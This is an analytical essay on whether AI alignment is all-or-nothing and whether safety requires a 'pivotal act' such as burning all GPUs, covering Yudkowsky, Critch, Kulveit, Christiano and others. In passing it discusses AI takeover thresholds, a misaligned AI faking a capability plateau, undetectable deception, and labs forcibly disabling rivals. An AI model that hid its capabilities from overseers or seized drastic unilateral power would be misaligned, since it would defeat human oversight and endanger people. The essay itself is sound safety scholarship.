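# All-or-nothing and continuous views of AI alignment, and whether saving the world takes a pivotal act

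## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise without being noticed. Some people who do this work hold an all-or-nothing view, that alignment succeeds or fails at a decisive point and most partial progress changes little. Others hold a continuous view, that alignment, danger and safety vary by degrees, so partial progress usually helps. Someone with the all-or-nothing view will tend to look for one decisive action, or "pivotal act", while someone with the continuous view will tend to look for many smaller measures. In this debate, a pivotal act usually means stopping anyone from building an AI that destroys the world.

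In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence is to cross "the gap between before and after", from the time when people can survive an AI's failures and study them to the time when they cannot. Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on alignment, quoted that line the same month in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* and replied that "reality is much more continuous". He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that neither good intentions nor the market will make AI safe. But he expects AI to gain its abilities gradually, with different skills passing the human level at different times, and he concludes that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

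Three other terms recur throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. People disagree about how long it will take and whether it will include useful intermediate stages.

Some of the disagreement about progress comes from differing definitions of "alignment". In an earlier essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak wrote that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about an AI that loves humanity. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also requires that people be able to get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from the agents they have built. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* holds that an obedient system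 is not aligned in the original sense of the word if a user can get it to write code that breaks the safeguards of other AI models and sets those models to work on dangerous research. A chatbot that reliably follows reasonable instructions is therefore fair progress by Barak's standard but only a little progress by this last one.

### Outcomes, progress and actions

People who argue about whether AI alignment is all-or-nothing often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the future will be either very good or lost, with little in between. The second is whether alignment methods that fail at the decisive point count for little. The third is whether safety takes a few very large actions or many moderate ones.

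Yudkowsky and Soares are less absolute about outcomes than their critics sometimes suppose. In the book's online resources, their answer to the question "Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?" begins with "No". They write that alignment need not be perfect and that a developer with enough understanding could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they add that a partly aligned AI would probably still bring catastrophe, and that an AI acting well 95 percent of the time today does not guarantee a good outcome.

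Others doubt that alignment settles the outcome. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, described worlds in which developers align individual human-level systems almost perfectly, yet humans end up powerless and with no idea what is going on. The philosopher William MacAskill, in an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, likewise expects humanity to spoil the future even if alignment goes well. The thesis of Barak's essay, by contrast, is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

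The dispute about progress is over what people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another of the book's online resources, that developers must align an AI before it is strong enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where nobody could test it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that any of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so strong that nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards.

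Barak pictures the same period as a series of models, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last and with more to do in the world. Researchers who have dealt with problems A₁ to Aₙ then need their methods to carry over to the next problem, Aₙ₊₁, and never have to leap from today's chatbots to an AI that could take over the world. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, agrees partly with each side. In early 2026 he told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that his team can improve its safeguards step by step along with its models. He also said that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet.

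Yudkowsky holds that only a very forceful action would stop every other developer from building a world-destroying AI. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that humanity needs to change course on that scale and that no AI too weak to be dangerous could bring the change about. But he wants many states, companies and other institutions to make the change in pieces, which he calls a pivotal process. Kulveit would rather look for "steering forces", lasting pressures such as profit or culture that shape what happens without any single decisive event.

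Set side by side, the answers combine in more than two ways.

| | Outcomes | Progress | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Close to binary: partial alignment probably still ends in catastrophe | Close to binary: the decisive case stays untested | Few and very large |
| Kulveit | Several kinds of bad future, some of them with well-aligned AIs | By degrees: systems in between allow more than one try | Many, including lasting pressures |
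| Critch | A dangerous path and a safer one | Left open in his essay | One very large change, made in pieces by many actors |
| Barak | By degrees, with extinction possible at the far end | By degrees: each generation of models gives lessons for the next | Many: continual measurement, monitoring and repair |

The clearest mixed case is Critch, who thinks as big as Yudkowsky does and still rejects the single act.

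Even if these questions are separate, people's answers to them are often correlated. Kulveit wrote that a person could consistently expect both a smooth takeoff and a sudden jump in how general an AI's reasoning is, but that in practice people tend to expect jumps everywhere or nowhere. He thinks that someone who assumes a jump in one important quantity goes on to assume jumps in others, and ends up sorting AIs into two groups. AIs in the first group cannot reason far from their training data, are too weak either to kill people or to help solve alignment, and deceive badly if they deceive at all. AIs in the second group can reason about anything, could help solve alignment but will kill people by default, and deceive in ways nobody can detect. "Weak acts" are then matched with the first group and "pivotal acts" with the second.

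Rob Bensinger, who defended the idea of pivotal acts against Kulveit that same June, rejects such general explanations. He thinks AGI is new in history and that people have to reason about it from its particulars.

### A step and a steep slope

Kulveit illustrated the difference between the two views with two cliffs. The first is a Heaviside step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The second looks the same from far away, but close up it is a very steep continuous curve.

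On an invented scale of ability, 10 stands for a preschool child and 90 for a superintelligence. If progress comes in a single step, an AI scores 10 at one moment and 90 at the next, and its developer would never see a 50, even by testing every second. If the score instead climbs evenly from 10 to 90 over 24 hours, hourly tests give 23 readings between the two ends, and the developer can stop the training at 50, twelve hours in. A developer who tests only once a week would see a 10 followed by a 90 and couldn't tell this gradual climb from a sudden jump.

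Readings are useful only if there is time to respond to them. If researchers need six months to find a fault, work out a remedy and check it, a 24-hour rise leaves no time for a complete round of repair, a two-year rise leaves time for four rounds, and a thirty-year rise leaves time for sixty. These three durations come from a discussion under Kulveit's post, where one commenter saw no practical difference between a jump and a 24-hour rise, expected that people would waste two years, and granted that thirty years would be different.

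Kulveit saw a difference even in the 24-hour case. An AI that learns so quickly would probably have had predecessors that also learned quickly, so the rest of the world would already have changed. Developers could also slow or stop the training, if their oversight works on the same timescale. He imagined a developer who keeps testing a large model on a set of tasks that call for deception. If ability grows continuously, the model will go through a period of trying to deceive and doing it badly, and researchers can study it then. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might have both the motive and the ability to fake a plateau near the human level. In the example, the developer would see a score of 50 when the true score was 80.

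Whether a curve has a step in it can also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Kulveit gave the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go. The jump in their strength looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of calendar time. Conversely, a commenter noted that if an AI begins to improve itself on a fixed amount of computing power, its ability rises vertically on a graph against computing power but continuously on a graph against time.

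AI capability can rise smoothly and still cross an important line. Suppose that on the same scale an AI becomes able to take over the world at 60. An AI that scores 59 and one that scores 61 are nearly the same system, but only the second can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares draw such a line between "before" and "after," based on whether an AI, or a group of AIs, correctly sees a realistic option of killing everyone. They guess that machine intelligence has threshold effects, meaning sudden gains at certain levels, but say that their argument does not depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

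In 2022, Kulveit listed thirteen of the numbered points in *AGI Ruin* as resting largely on an assumption of discontinuity. A commenter answered that several of them concern the order in which things happen as an AI steadily improves. For example, one claim is that the AI will be able to kill everyone before it can help its makers carry out a pivotal act, and another is that its makers will lose the ability to understand its inner workings before it can kill everyone. Such claims could be true even if AI improves gradually. Kulveit himself wrote that continuity does not imply safety. He thinks it makes some disaster scenarios less likely but introduces others.

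### From 2015 to 2026

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky co-founded it and Soares is its president. The term "pivotal act" goes back to a 2015 page on Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) recounts that the page reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page includes a request not to stretch the term to anything that might help a little, since almost any project has some connection to the fate of the world. People stretched it anyway, often to mean whatever would delay AGI by a few years or decades.

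The term spread when MIRI published *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a set of informal, largely unedited chat logs between Yudkowsky and researchers from other organisations, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. According to MIRI's overview, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed pivotal acts in talks held from 5 to 12 September. Christiano, who had defended a continuous view of takeoff in 2018, debated takeoff speed with Yudkowsky. Kulveit thought the two had moved very little towards agreement. MIRI published the last of the logs at the end of February 2022.

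The exchanges of that spring and summer set out most of the positions people still argue from. On 1 April Yudkowsky published his "Death with Dignity" post, which proposed judging work on AI by how much it raises the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Critch wrote a first essay against planning to carry out a pivotal act. *AGI Ruin*, Kulveit's post on continuity and his objections to the term "pivotal act" followed in June. Critch's essay on pivotal processes came out on 17 June, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer.

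*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the argument to general readers on 16 September 2025. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI had come to believe that the public was tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if someone put the case plainly. Barak published his response the same month. In December a review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

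By early 2026 some researchers had become less worried. The publication Transformer reported that the expectation that alignment had to be right the first time was fading. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Later in the year AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, and calls for slower development increased, some of them from the heads of AI companies.

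## Burning all GPUs and the case for one decisive act

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the graphics processing units that people use to train and run most AI systems. He uses it to show roughly how much power an AI would need to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world, not as a recommendation. His argument that anyone needs this much power starts from his narrow definition of "pivotal act".

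### What counts as pivotal

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky called the term "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it beyond actions that still matter in a billion years. In his example, a funder who worries that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers may apply with papers they know they can finish, such as one on unemployment among truck drivers or one on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. If the funder objects that neither problem threatens humanity, an applicant can answer that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. That is possible, but Yudkowsky objects that having some effect is far from having a decisive one.

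He also explained how to spot such arguments, which usually include a step where the proposed work becomes one of many contributions to a large pool. His example is an AI that can output only proofs of theorems that people have picked in advance, with a second program checking each proof. It would advance mathematics, which alignment researchers use, but so many other things advance mathematics that it would hardly change the odds of survival. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market also fail the test. Making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive could pass it. Yudkowsky considered a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies a borderline case.

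He admitted that nobody would need to sort projects this way if people could reliably quantify how much each one improves the long-run future. He thought they probably couldn't, so the guarded term is a rough substitute for that calculation.

The term had an engineering purpose too. A developer who cannot give an AI the whole of human values might still build one for a single task, and a well-chosen task could make the AI much safer to build. The task also has to matter, since, as Yudkowsky noted, Google Maps is perfectly safe but cannot be used to save the world. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by a member of MIRI's staff, follows the same reasoning. It argues that making one of the first AGIs share all our core values is close to impossible, but that a developer who used an early AGI for a pivotal act, or found some other way to pause everyone's work on AGI,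 could then take as long as necessary over the rest.

Until late 2021 the word "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This confused people. Someone who asked how hard pivotal acts tend to be could get two very different answers, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor changed the Arbital entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how people had come to use the term. A pivotal act now means a good action that decisively settles a win or drastically raises the probability of one, and the bad events are called existential catastrophes.

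Awkwardly, the change means that nobody can be sure an action is pivotal until they know how it turned out. A laboratory that shut down all its rivals might seem to have carried out a pivotal act. But if it then built a misaligned superintelligence itself, the shutdown would not have been pivotal, because it would have changed only who caused the catastrophe.

### A deck of cards and fifty researchers

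Yudkowsky illustrated the definition with a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. Most of the cards are lesser ones, such as chess programs and voice assistants. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that companies will build voice assistants because consumers want those and not general AI. He replied that the assistants may well come first, but the dealing continues after them.

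A joker that permanently kept every ace out of play would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the probability of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent. Yudkowsky called that last card highly desirable, but it would leave the players in the same game as before.

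The example works well against people who exaggerate the importance of a single project, but it does much less to show that safety needs one. Eighty cards that each added one percentage point would also raise the probability of a red ace from 10 percent to 90, and none of them would be pivotal. Whether anyone can find eighty such cards, and whether their effects would add up, depends on the facts about AI rather than on the definition, and people who search only for pivotal cards won't find out.

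Another hypothetical example on Arbital shows that a pivotal act need not be violent. An AI can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology (machines built with single-molecule precision), but its makers have kept it from modelling human minds in much detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as computer programs at high speed with as little error as possible. It finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. Its makers then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

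At that rate each researcher gets more than 27 years of thinking time per day. If the nearest rival project is six months from building a dangerous AI, each of the fifty has 5,000 years to work on alignment and check the results. They might still fail, and Yudkowsky said that the uploading would not by itself save the world. He counted it as pivotal because there would be no uploads without it, so they are not one contribution among many. The best strategy for everyone would also change greatly, because the researchers would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

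Some people who favour pivotal acts prefer fast human uploads to burning hardware. A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could follow AI projects around the world and step in before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale. *An artificially structured argument* includes a guess that the monitoring would be fairly easy once careful developers could cheaply run at 1,000 times everyone else's speed. The hard part would be learning how to emulate a brain. A standard objection is that anyone with the technology to run human minds at such speeds could probably run an AI at least as capable, so the danger may arrive before the uploads do.

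### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that somebody will have to carry out an act on this scale. The steps are roughly these:

1. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
2. If the powerful developers all hold back, they only delay this. To prevent it, progress in computer hardware and in software would both have to stop completely across the whole Earth.
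3. A developer who builds a weak, safe AI and goes no further does nothing to stop the others.
4. Nobody can stop the others by using an AI that is safe only because it is weak. In other words, there are no weak pivotal acts.
5. So while only one developer or a few have AGI, one of them must align an AI that is strong enough to be dangerous, and use it for some very large task that prevents everyone else from building a world-destroying AI.

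People often respond to the case for a decisive act by proposing uses of AI that seem safe. Yudkowsky usually answers that the proposed use either requires dangerously capable AI or leaves another laboratory free to destroy the world six months later. His example of such a laboratory was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly dismissed talk of AGI safety. He compared an AI that merely does nothing dangerous to a sponge, which is also safe but wouldn't stop the other laboratory.

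Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" to show the size of the task in step 5. An AI could do it by designing tiny machines that spread through the world and find the chips. He thinks this would be a bad choice in practice because the machines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He described the example as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He also chose it because he believed that every known pivotal act was outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public will tolerate, and he wanted an example that he could truthfully say he did not advocate. He later told Critch that he had chosen the phrase "to be frank about these things being scary".

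He uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because either the AI in question could never do such a thing, or an AI that could do it would not be easy to align. The test is demanding, although his standard for success is only a real chance that some people survive.

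Burning all GPUs would not be enough by itself, because factories could make more and most governments would treat whoever did it as an enemy. The laboratory would need a lasting way to stop people from making or using new chips, and it would need to survive those governments' response. One critic concluded that any real pivotal act would come close to making the laboratory a world government. If so, the example may not overestimate the power a pivotal act needs, and the AI that Yudkowsky wants someone to align would have to be more general than one that can only find and destroy chips.

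Most of the argument depends on step 4. Yudkowsky said that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because none exists, and that there is no reason one should. Preventing any other AGI from being built takes a great deal of power. The people attempting this face opponents who are about as capable and don't want to be stopped. If they can't stop those opponents now, they are hoping for an AI that can do what they couldn't have worked out for themselves, and he thinks no such AI is safe by default. He mentioned the idea of releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He wrote that this would be "cool", but that some other laboratory would still destroy the world.

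Yudkowsky also made an argument about training. An AI can learn a safe, easily repeated task by failing at it a million times. It can't practice building nanotechnology that way, or burning all GPUs, because people would notice the failed attempts at burning GPUs long before the thousandth. So the AI's abilities and its alignment must both extend far beyond the conditions of its training. He knew of no pivotal act that didn't require this.

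*An artificially structured argument* offers weaker support for the same claim. It infers that weak pivotal acts very likely don't exist from the fact that nobody has come up with one, and acknowledges that MIRI has never published a detailed account of pivotal acts. A failed search is some evidence, but how much depends on who searched and what they would have accepted. People using the guarded definition look for one action that is sufficient, or nearly so, by itself, so they would pass over a group of weaker measures that are sufficient only together.

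### Rivals and restraint

The claim that dangerous AI will spread quickly has the best support. *An artificially structured argument* notes that other groups did not need ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and that plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly. It predicts that AGI will spread within months or a few years and treats even one year without any monitoring or intervention as a serious risk.

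Evidence from 2026 also supports this claim. Several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have models of similar capability, and none is close to two years ahead. This does not confirm Yudkowsky's figures, because his two years begin only when somebody can destroy the world. But a long lead at that point would be surprising, since nobody has kept one so far.

The same record makes Yudkowsky's conclusion harder to act on. A laboratory whose rivals are a few months behind has only those months to align its AI, choose an act and complete it. Its rivals could resist using AIs nearly as strong as its own. Yudkowsky's plan needs a developer with a large lead, but his first premise is that leads are short. He might well agree, since he was listing reasons to expect disaster, not promising that anyone would complete the act.

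It also seems right that, with several laboratories so close together, restraint by one or two of them would mostly cause a delay. That delay may still be very valuable. A commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* pointed out that a delay can even be pivotal if somebody has a second plan that needs the time. If that plan works whenever humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, six years are enough. Without such a plan, the delay would have to last as long as alignment research takes.

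In his second premise, Yudkowsky also allows that a complete worldwide stop would remove the deadline. *An artificially structured argument* makes the same exception for a sufficiently strict ban that governments enforce everywhere. To reach the conclusion from the numbered steps, a reader must therefore also believe that governments will not impose such a ban. That belief is a political judgement, while most of what Yudkowsky wrote in these points is about technology.

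A safe leading project might not have to stop its rivals. A commenter under Critch's first essay suggested that it might instead protect people by supplying vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attacks and helping others to reach agreements. It could also use its commercial lead to grow faster than the rest. But the commenter conceded that safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one. Critch accepts that if other projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction.

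### Christiano's smaller steps

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and named three other ways aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. By "free energy" he presumably meant easy opportunities, such as poorly guarded computers or profitable work that nobody is doing. He thinks these uses of AI could greatly reduce the risk even though no particular act is pivotal.

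This amounts to denying step 4. Christiano says nobody needs a weak pivotal act, because AIs that are not yet catastrophically dangerous can do a lot of useful work. He expects that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced research and development.

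Christiano also responds to the argument about training by saying that early AIs will probably carry out large technical projects by learning smaller tasks, on which they get feedback quickly, and then combining those skills in big collaborations that include many humans at first. No single AI would then have to go straight from safe practice to building nanotechnology. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could check an AI's contributions to alignment research, but Christiano replies that verifying a result is much easier than producing it in nearly every field.

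He described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", so readers get an informed researcher's expectations but little proof. He also agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said. He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, though he thought they could learn something from earlier ones. He thought an AI takeover could look like a sudden coup. Once AI was having a large effect on the world, he expected it to take years for the world to become unrecognisable, with a real chance that it would take only months.

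Those concessions matter for his own three routes. A convincing demonstration of danger helps only if people respond productively, and Christiano wrote that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic led him to lower that estimate. He also accepted that handing alignment research to AIs doesn't make the problem go away, since AIs aren't guaranteed to succeed where people have failed.

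His underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how long AIs will be useful before they become deadly. If that period lasts several years, many modest improvements have time to accumulate. If it lasts a few weeks, the three routes have little time to work, and Yudkowsky's demand for one strong act looks more reasonable. The argument about pivotal acts therefore depends on the older one about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly or gradually.

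In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI laboratory gains a "decisive strategic advantage", or overwhelming hard power, and uses it for a fairly limited policy such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano also objected that a laboratory with that much power could dictate any new world order it liked, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would react and how hard a secret takeover would be.

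Governments have rarely managed anything like a worldwide restriction on powerful computers, and Christiano agreed that it would be an unusual success. He still thought its chances were much better than the chances Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. Anyone who prefers the laboratory's route must therefore be extremely confident that ordinary political influence will fail, and Christiano did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence. I think this is the hardest of his points to answer, because by Yudkowsky's own estimate the decisive act would almost certainly end with everyone dead, which makes it a poor alternative even to a policy that will probably fail.

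### The laboratory that plans to act alone

Two months before *AGI Ruin*, Andrew Critch had criticised the idea on other grounds. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he asked what would happen to an organisation that spent years planning to shut down every other AGI project by force. By force he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A laboratory might hack its competitors and destroy their data, or use tiny robots to destroy their hardware. It might also flood the media with automated campaigns against them, or demonstrate that it could do such things and threaten to do them.

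Critch argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the staff grows, colleagues know each other less well and begin to suspect that some will defect from the plan. If the laboratory gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the laboratory down or defend themselves.

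The effects on rivals may be worse. People change jobs, so the plan leaks. Other companies learn that a competitor is willing to invade their property, and their employees may fear for their own safety if the attack goes wrong. Critch expects these companies to race harder and take more risks, which would work against the first laboratory's aim of making the world safe from careless developers.

Critch did not test these predictions about how people behave against the history of any actual laboratory. He did have some evidence that the plan had real supporters, since he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AGI laboratories should shut down other AGI laboratories by force. Others had joked that some company should "melt all the chip fabs" and left it unclear whether they meant it. He also said that the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic,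 did not seem to support such forcible shutdowns.

His second complaint is about logic. The people he had met argued that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. Critch accepted both claims, though he would say that "the world", not "the group", lets the other projects continue. He denied that the first group must therefore build weapons against its rivals' hardware, because he thought this wrongly assumed that the group has to do everything itself. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they can help to bring in regulation.

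Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests devices that disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these devices. An AGI that designs or directs an attack on other people's property might be misaligned in ways its makers do not understand, and the plan would cause the distrust and racing he had already described. In his later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he spread the work over many people and institutions.

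A commenter under the first essay argued that defenders of pivotal acts commit no fallacy. In the commenter's view, they know outsiders could help but expect them not to, because they picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The same commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by a single group is harmful.

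That reply rebuts the charge of bad logic but leaves open whether the pessimism is justified. Another defender argued that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting every major government to act together, and guessed that a lone actor was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence for so large a difference. The guess is also hard to reconcile with the likelihood that a lone actor would face those governments as enemies the day after acting.

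According to *An artificially structured argument*, people at MIRI do have an unusually low opinion of governments' good sense, but the main reason they expect governments to respond badly may be that they expect sudden, rapid gains in AI ability. Critch's plan needs time for a company to show what its AI can do, for officials to believe it and for new rules to take effect. Someone who expects dangerous AI to appear with little warning will doubt there is enough time, however sensible the officials are.

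A commenter made the most useful suggestion in the discussion, which was that technical ability can make up for a lack of political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Every realistic strategy needs some of both abilities. Critch welcomed the idea and said that the debate had been treating a trade-off as an either-or choice.

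The trade-off also weakens the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky asks what an AI could do for a small group that everyone else opposes, and in that case he is probably right that only a very strong AI would be enough. With political support, the AI would not need to be as strong. An AI that could never find and destroy every GPU on Earth might still help inspectors find the large data centres, if governments had already agreed to inspections.

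## The nuclear power station and the case against heroic acts

Critch worried about what would happen if a laboratory planned a pivotal act, while Kulveit objected to the term itself. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had asked people to keep to the term's narrow definition in a post titled *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. In a June 2022 comment on that post, Kulveit replied that people would think better about AI risk if they dropped the term altogether. He thought those who use it draw an artificial line through the range of possible actions and then look for heroic ones.

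Kulveit's example was a nuclear power station. Engineers make a station safe by intervening at a large share of the points where something could go wrong, rather than relying on one strong measure at a single point. They also add layers of defence so that a failure in one part does not spread. Heroes can still matter. Firefighters might save a station by bringing emergency cooling, and Kulveit granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down safely. He claimed only that most of a station's safety comes from other kinds of measure, and that the same is true of AI.

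The real firefighters at Chernobyl are an example of both parts of that claim. CTIF's *Chernobyl 40 Year Anniversary April 2026* reports that Michael Kuk, a firefighter and author, credits them with preventing a larger catastrophe. But they could start work only after the reactor had exploded.

### From one label to two kinds of AI

Kulveit described how someone who starts with pivotal acts can end up dividing almost everything in two. They first separate pivotal acts from all other actions, then separate AI systems into strong ones, which could carry out a pivotal act, and weak ones, which could not. They divide research tools the same way, so interpretability tools, which researchers use to try to read what is going on inside an AI, count as weak if they help only with weak systems. After a few more rounds, he wrote, only a few quantities are still continuous and the rest have become labels.

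Dividing AIs into weak and strong can hide the cases in between. Suppose an interpretability tool exposes 90 percent of the deceptive plans of today's models, 60 percent of those of a much more capable model and 20 percent of those of a superintelligence. A researcher who plots the three figures can see the tool getting worse as AI becomes more capable, and can ask how to slow the decline. Someone who thinks only in terms of weak and strong AIs would conclude that the tool works on the first kind and fails on the second. They would overlook the middle model, although the most useful work may be on models like it.

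In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit presented the two boxes as a table of systems before and after a cliff. The middle column below adds what he expects between them if change is continuous.

| | Before the cliff | In between | After the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Cannot think well about subjects far from its training data | Reasons generally, but within tight limits | Carries its abilities over to distant subjects |
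| Strength | Won't kill people and won't help solve alignment | Slightly superhuman in some useful field, still bad at plans to kill everyone | Could help solve alignment, but kills people by default if unaligned |
| Deception | May be misaligned, but doesn't hide it competently | Has some deceptive tendencies and acts on them badly | Deceives in ways people cannot notice |
| Actions | Weak acts | Many changes that add up | Pivotal acts |

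Someone who sees only the outer columns will expect alignment methods from one side to fail without warning on the other. They will also find it natural that no weak pivotal act exists, since any AI strong enough for the act is labeled as one that kills people by default. Yudkowsky gives other reasons for thinking no such act exists, chiefly the strength of the opponents his developer would face. Kulveit could therefore be right that the labels are too coarse without having refuted Yudkowsky's claim.

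### A tidier problem that may be harder

Kulveit called thinking in pivotal acts a "wrong-way reduction", a phrase he took from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy, ambiguous problem with a neat one that turns out to be harder. Nobody can say exactly where the problem of AI risk begins and ends, and it is a relief to brainstorm neat stories about nanobots that destroy GPUs instead. But a laboratory that carried out the nanobot story would have to align a very powerful AI and then survive the response of governments, which isn't obviously easier than the messy problem.

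To show how unusual such a solution would be, Kulveit challenged readers to name a pivotal act, or even a pivotal event, from the past three billion years. Two possible answers are the first organisms that gave off oxygen and the evolution of human intelligence. Nobody planned either, so they give little guidance to people who want to cause such an event on purpose.

Rob Bensinger thought Kulveit's rules were too general to guide anyone. If complex systems usually become safe through many small changes but humanity now faces an exception, people could not learn this from the rule, and those who relied on it too heavily would die. He argued that someone who describes the arrival of AGI only as a "complex event" ignores nearly everything known about it and hopes that the one remaining bit of information settles the question. He preferred to reason from facts about computer science and how engineers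 build these systems.

He gave much the same answer to the three-billion-year challenge. AGI is new in history and at most weakly resembles the arrival of human intelligence, and the rarity of heroes in the past doesn't make AGI less dangerous if nobody acts. Bensinger thought that AGI would destroy the world by default and that various deliberate actions could prevent this, but that no smooth process would lead from 2022 to a wonderful future without any major action or event.

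Bensinger also denied that carrying out a pivotal act is harder than getting AI companies to become gradually more responsible. He argued that the difficulties of a pivotal act are easier to see because anyone describing one has to say who does what and in which order, while people who hope for gradual improvement have named no steps. He thought that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had mostly stayed vague in this way, and so had avoided planning, trade-offs and unpleasant facts.

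This is his best argument, and it applies to Kulveit's comments. They describe a method for finding measures and give several examples, but no plan that someone could check from beginning to end.

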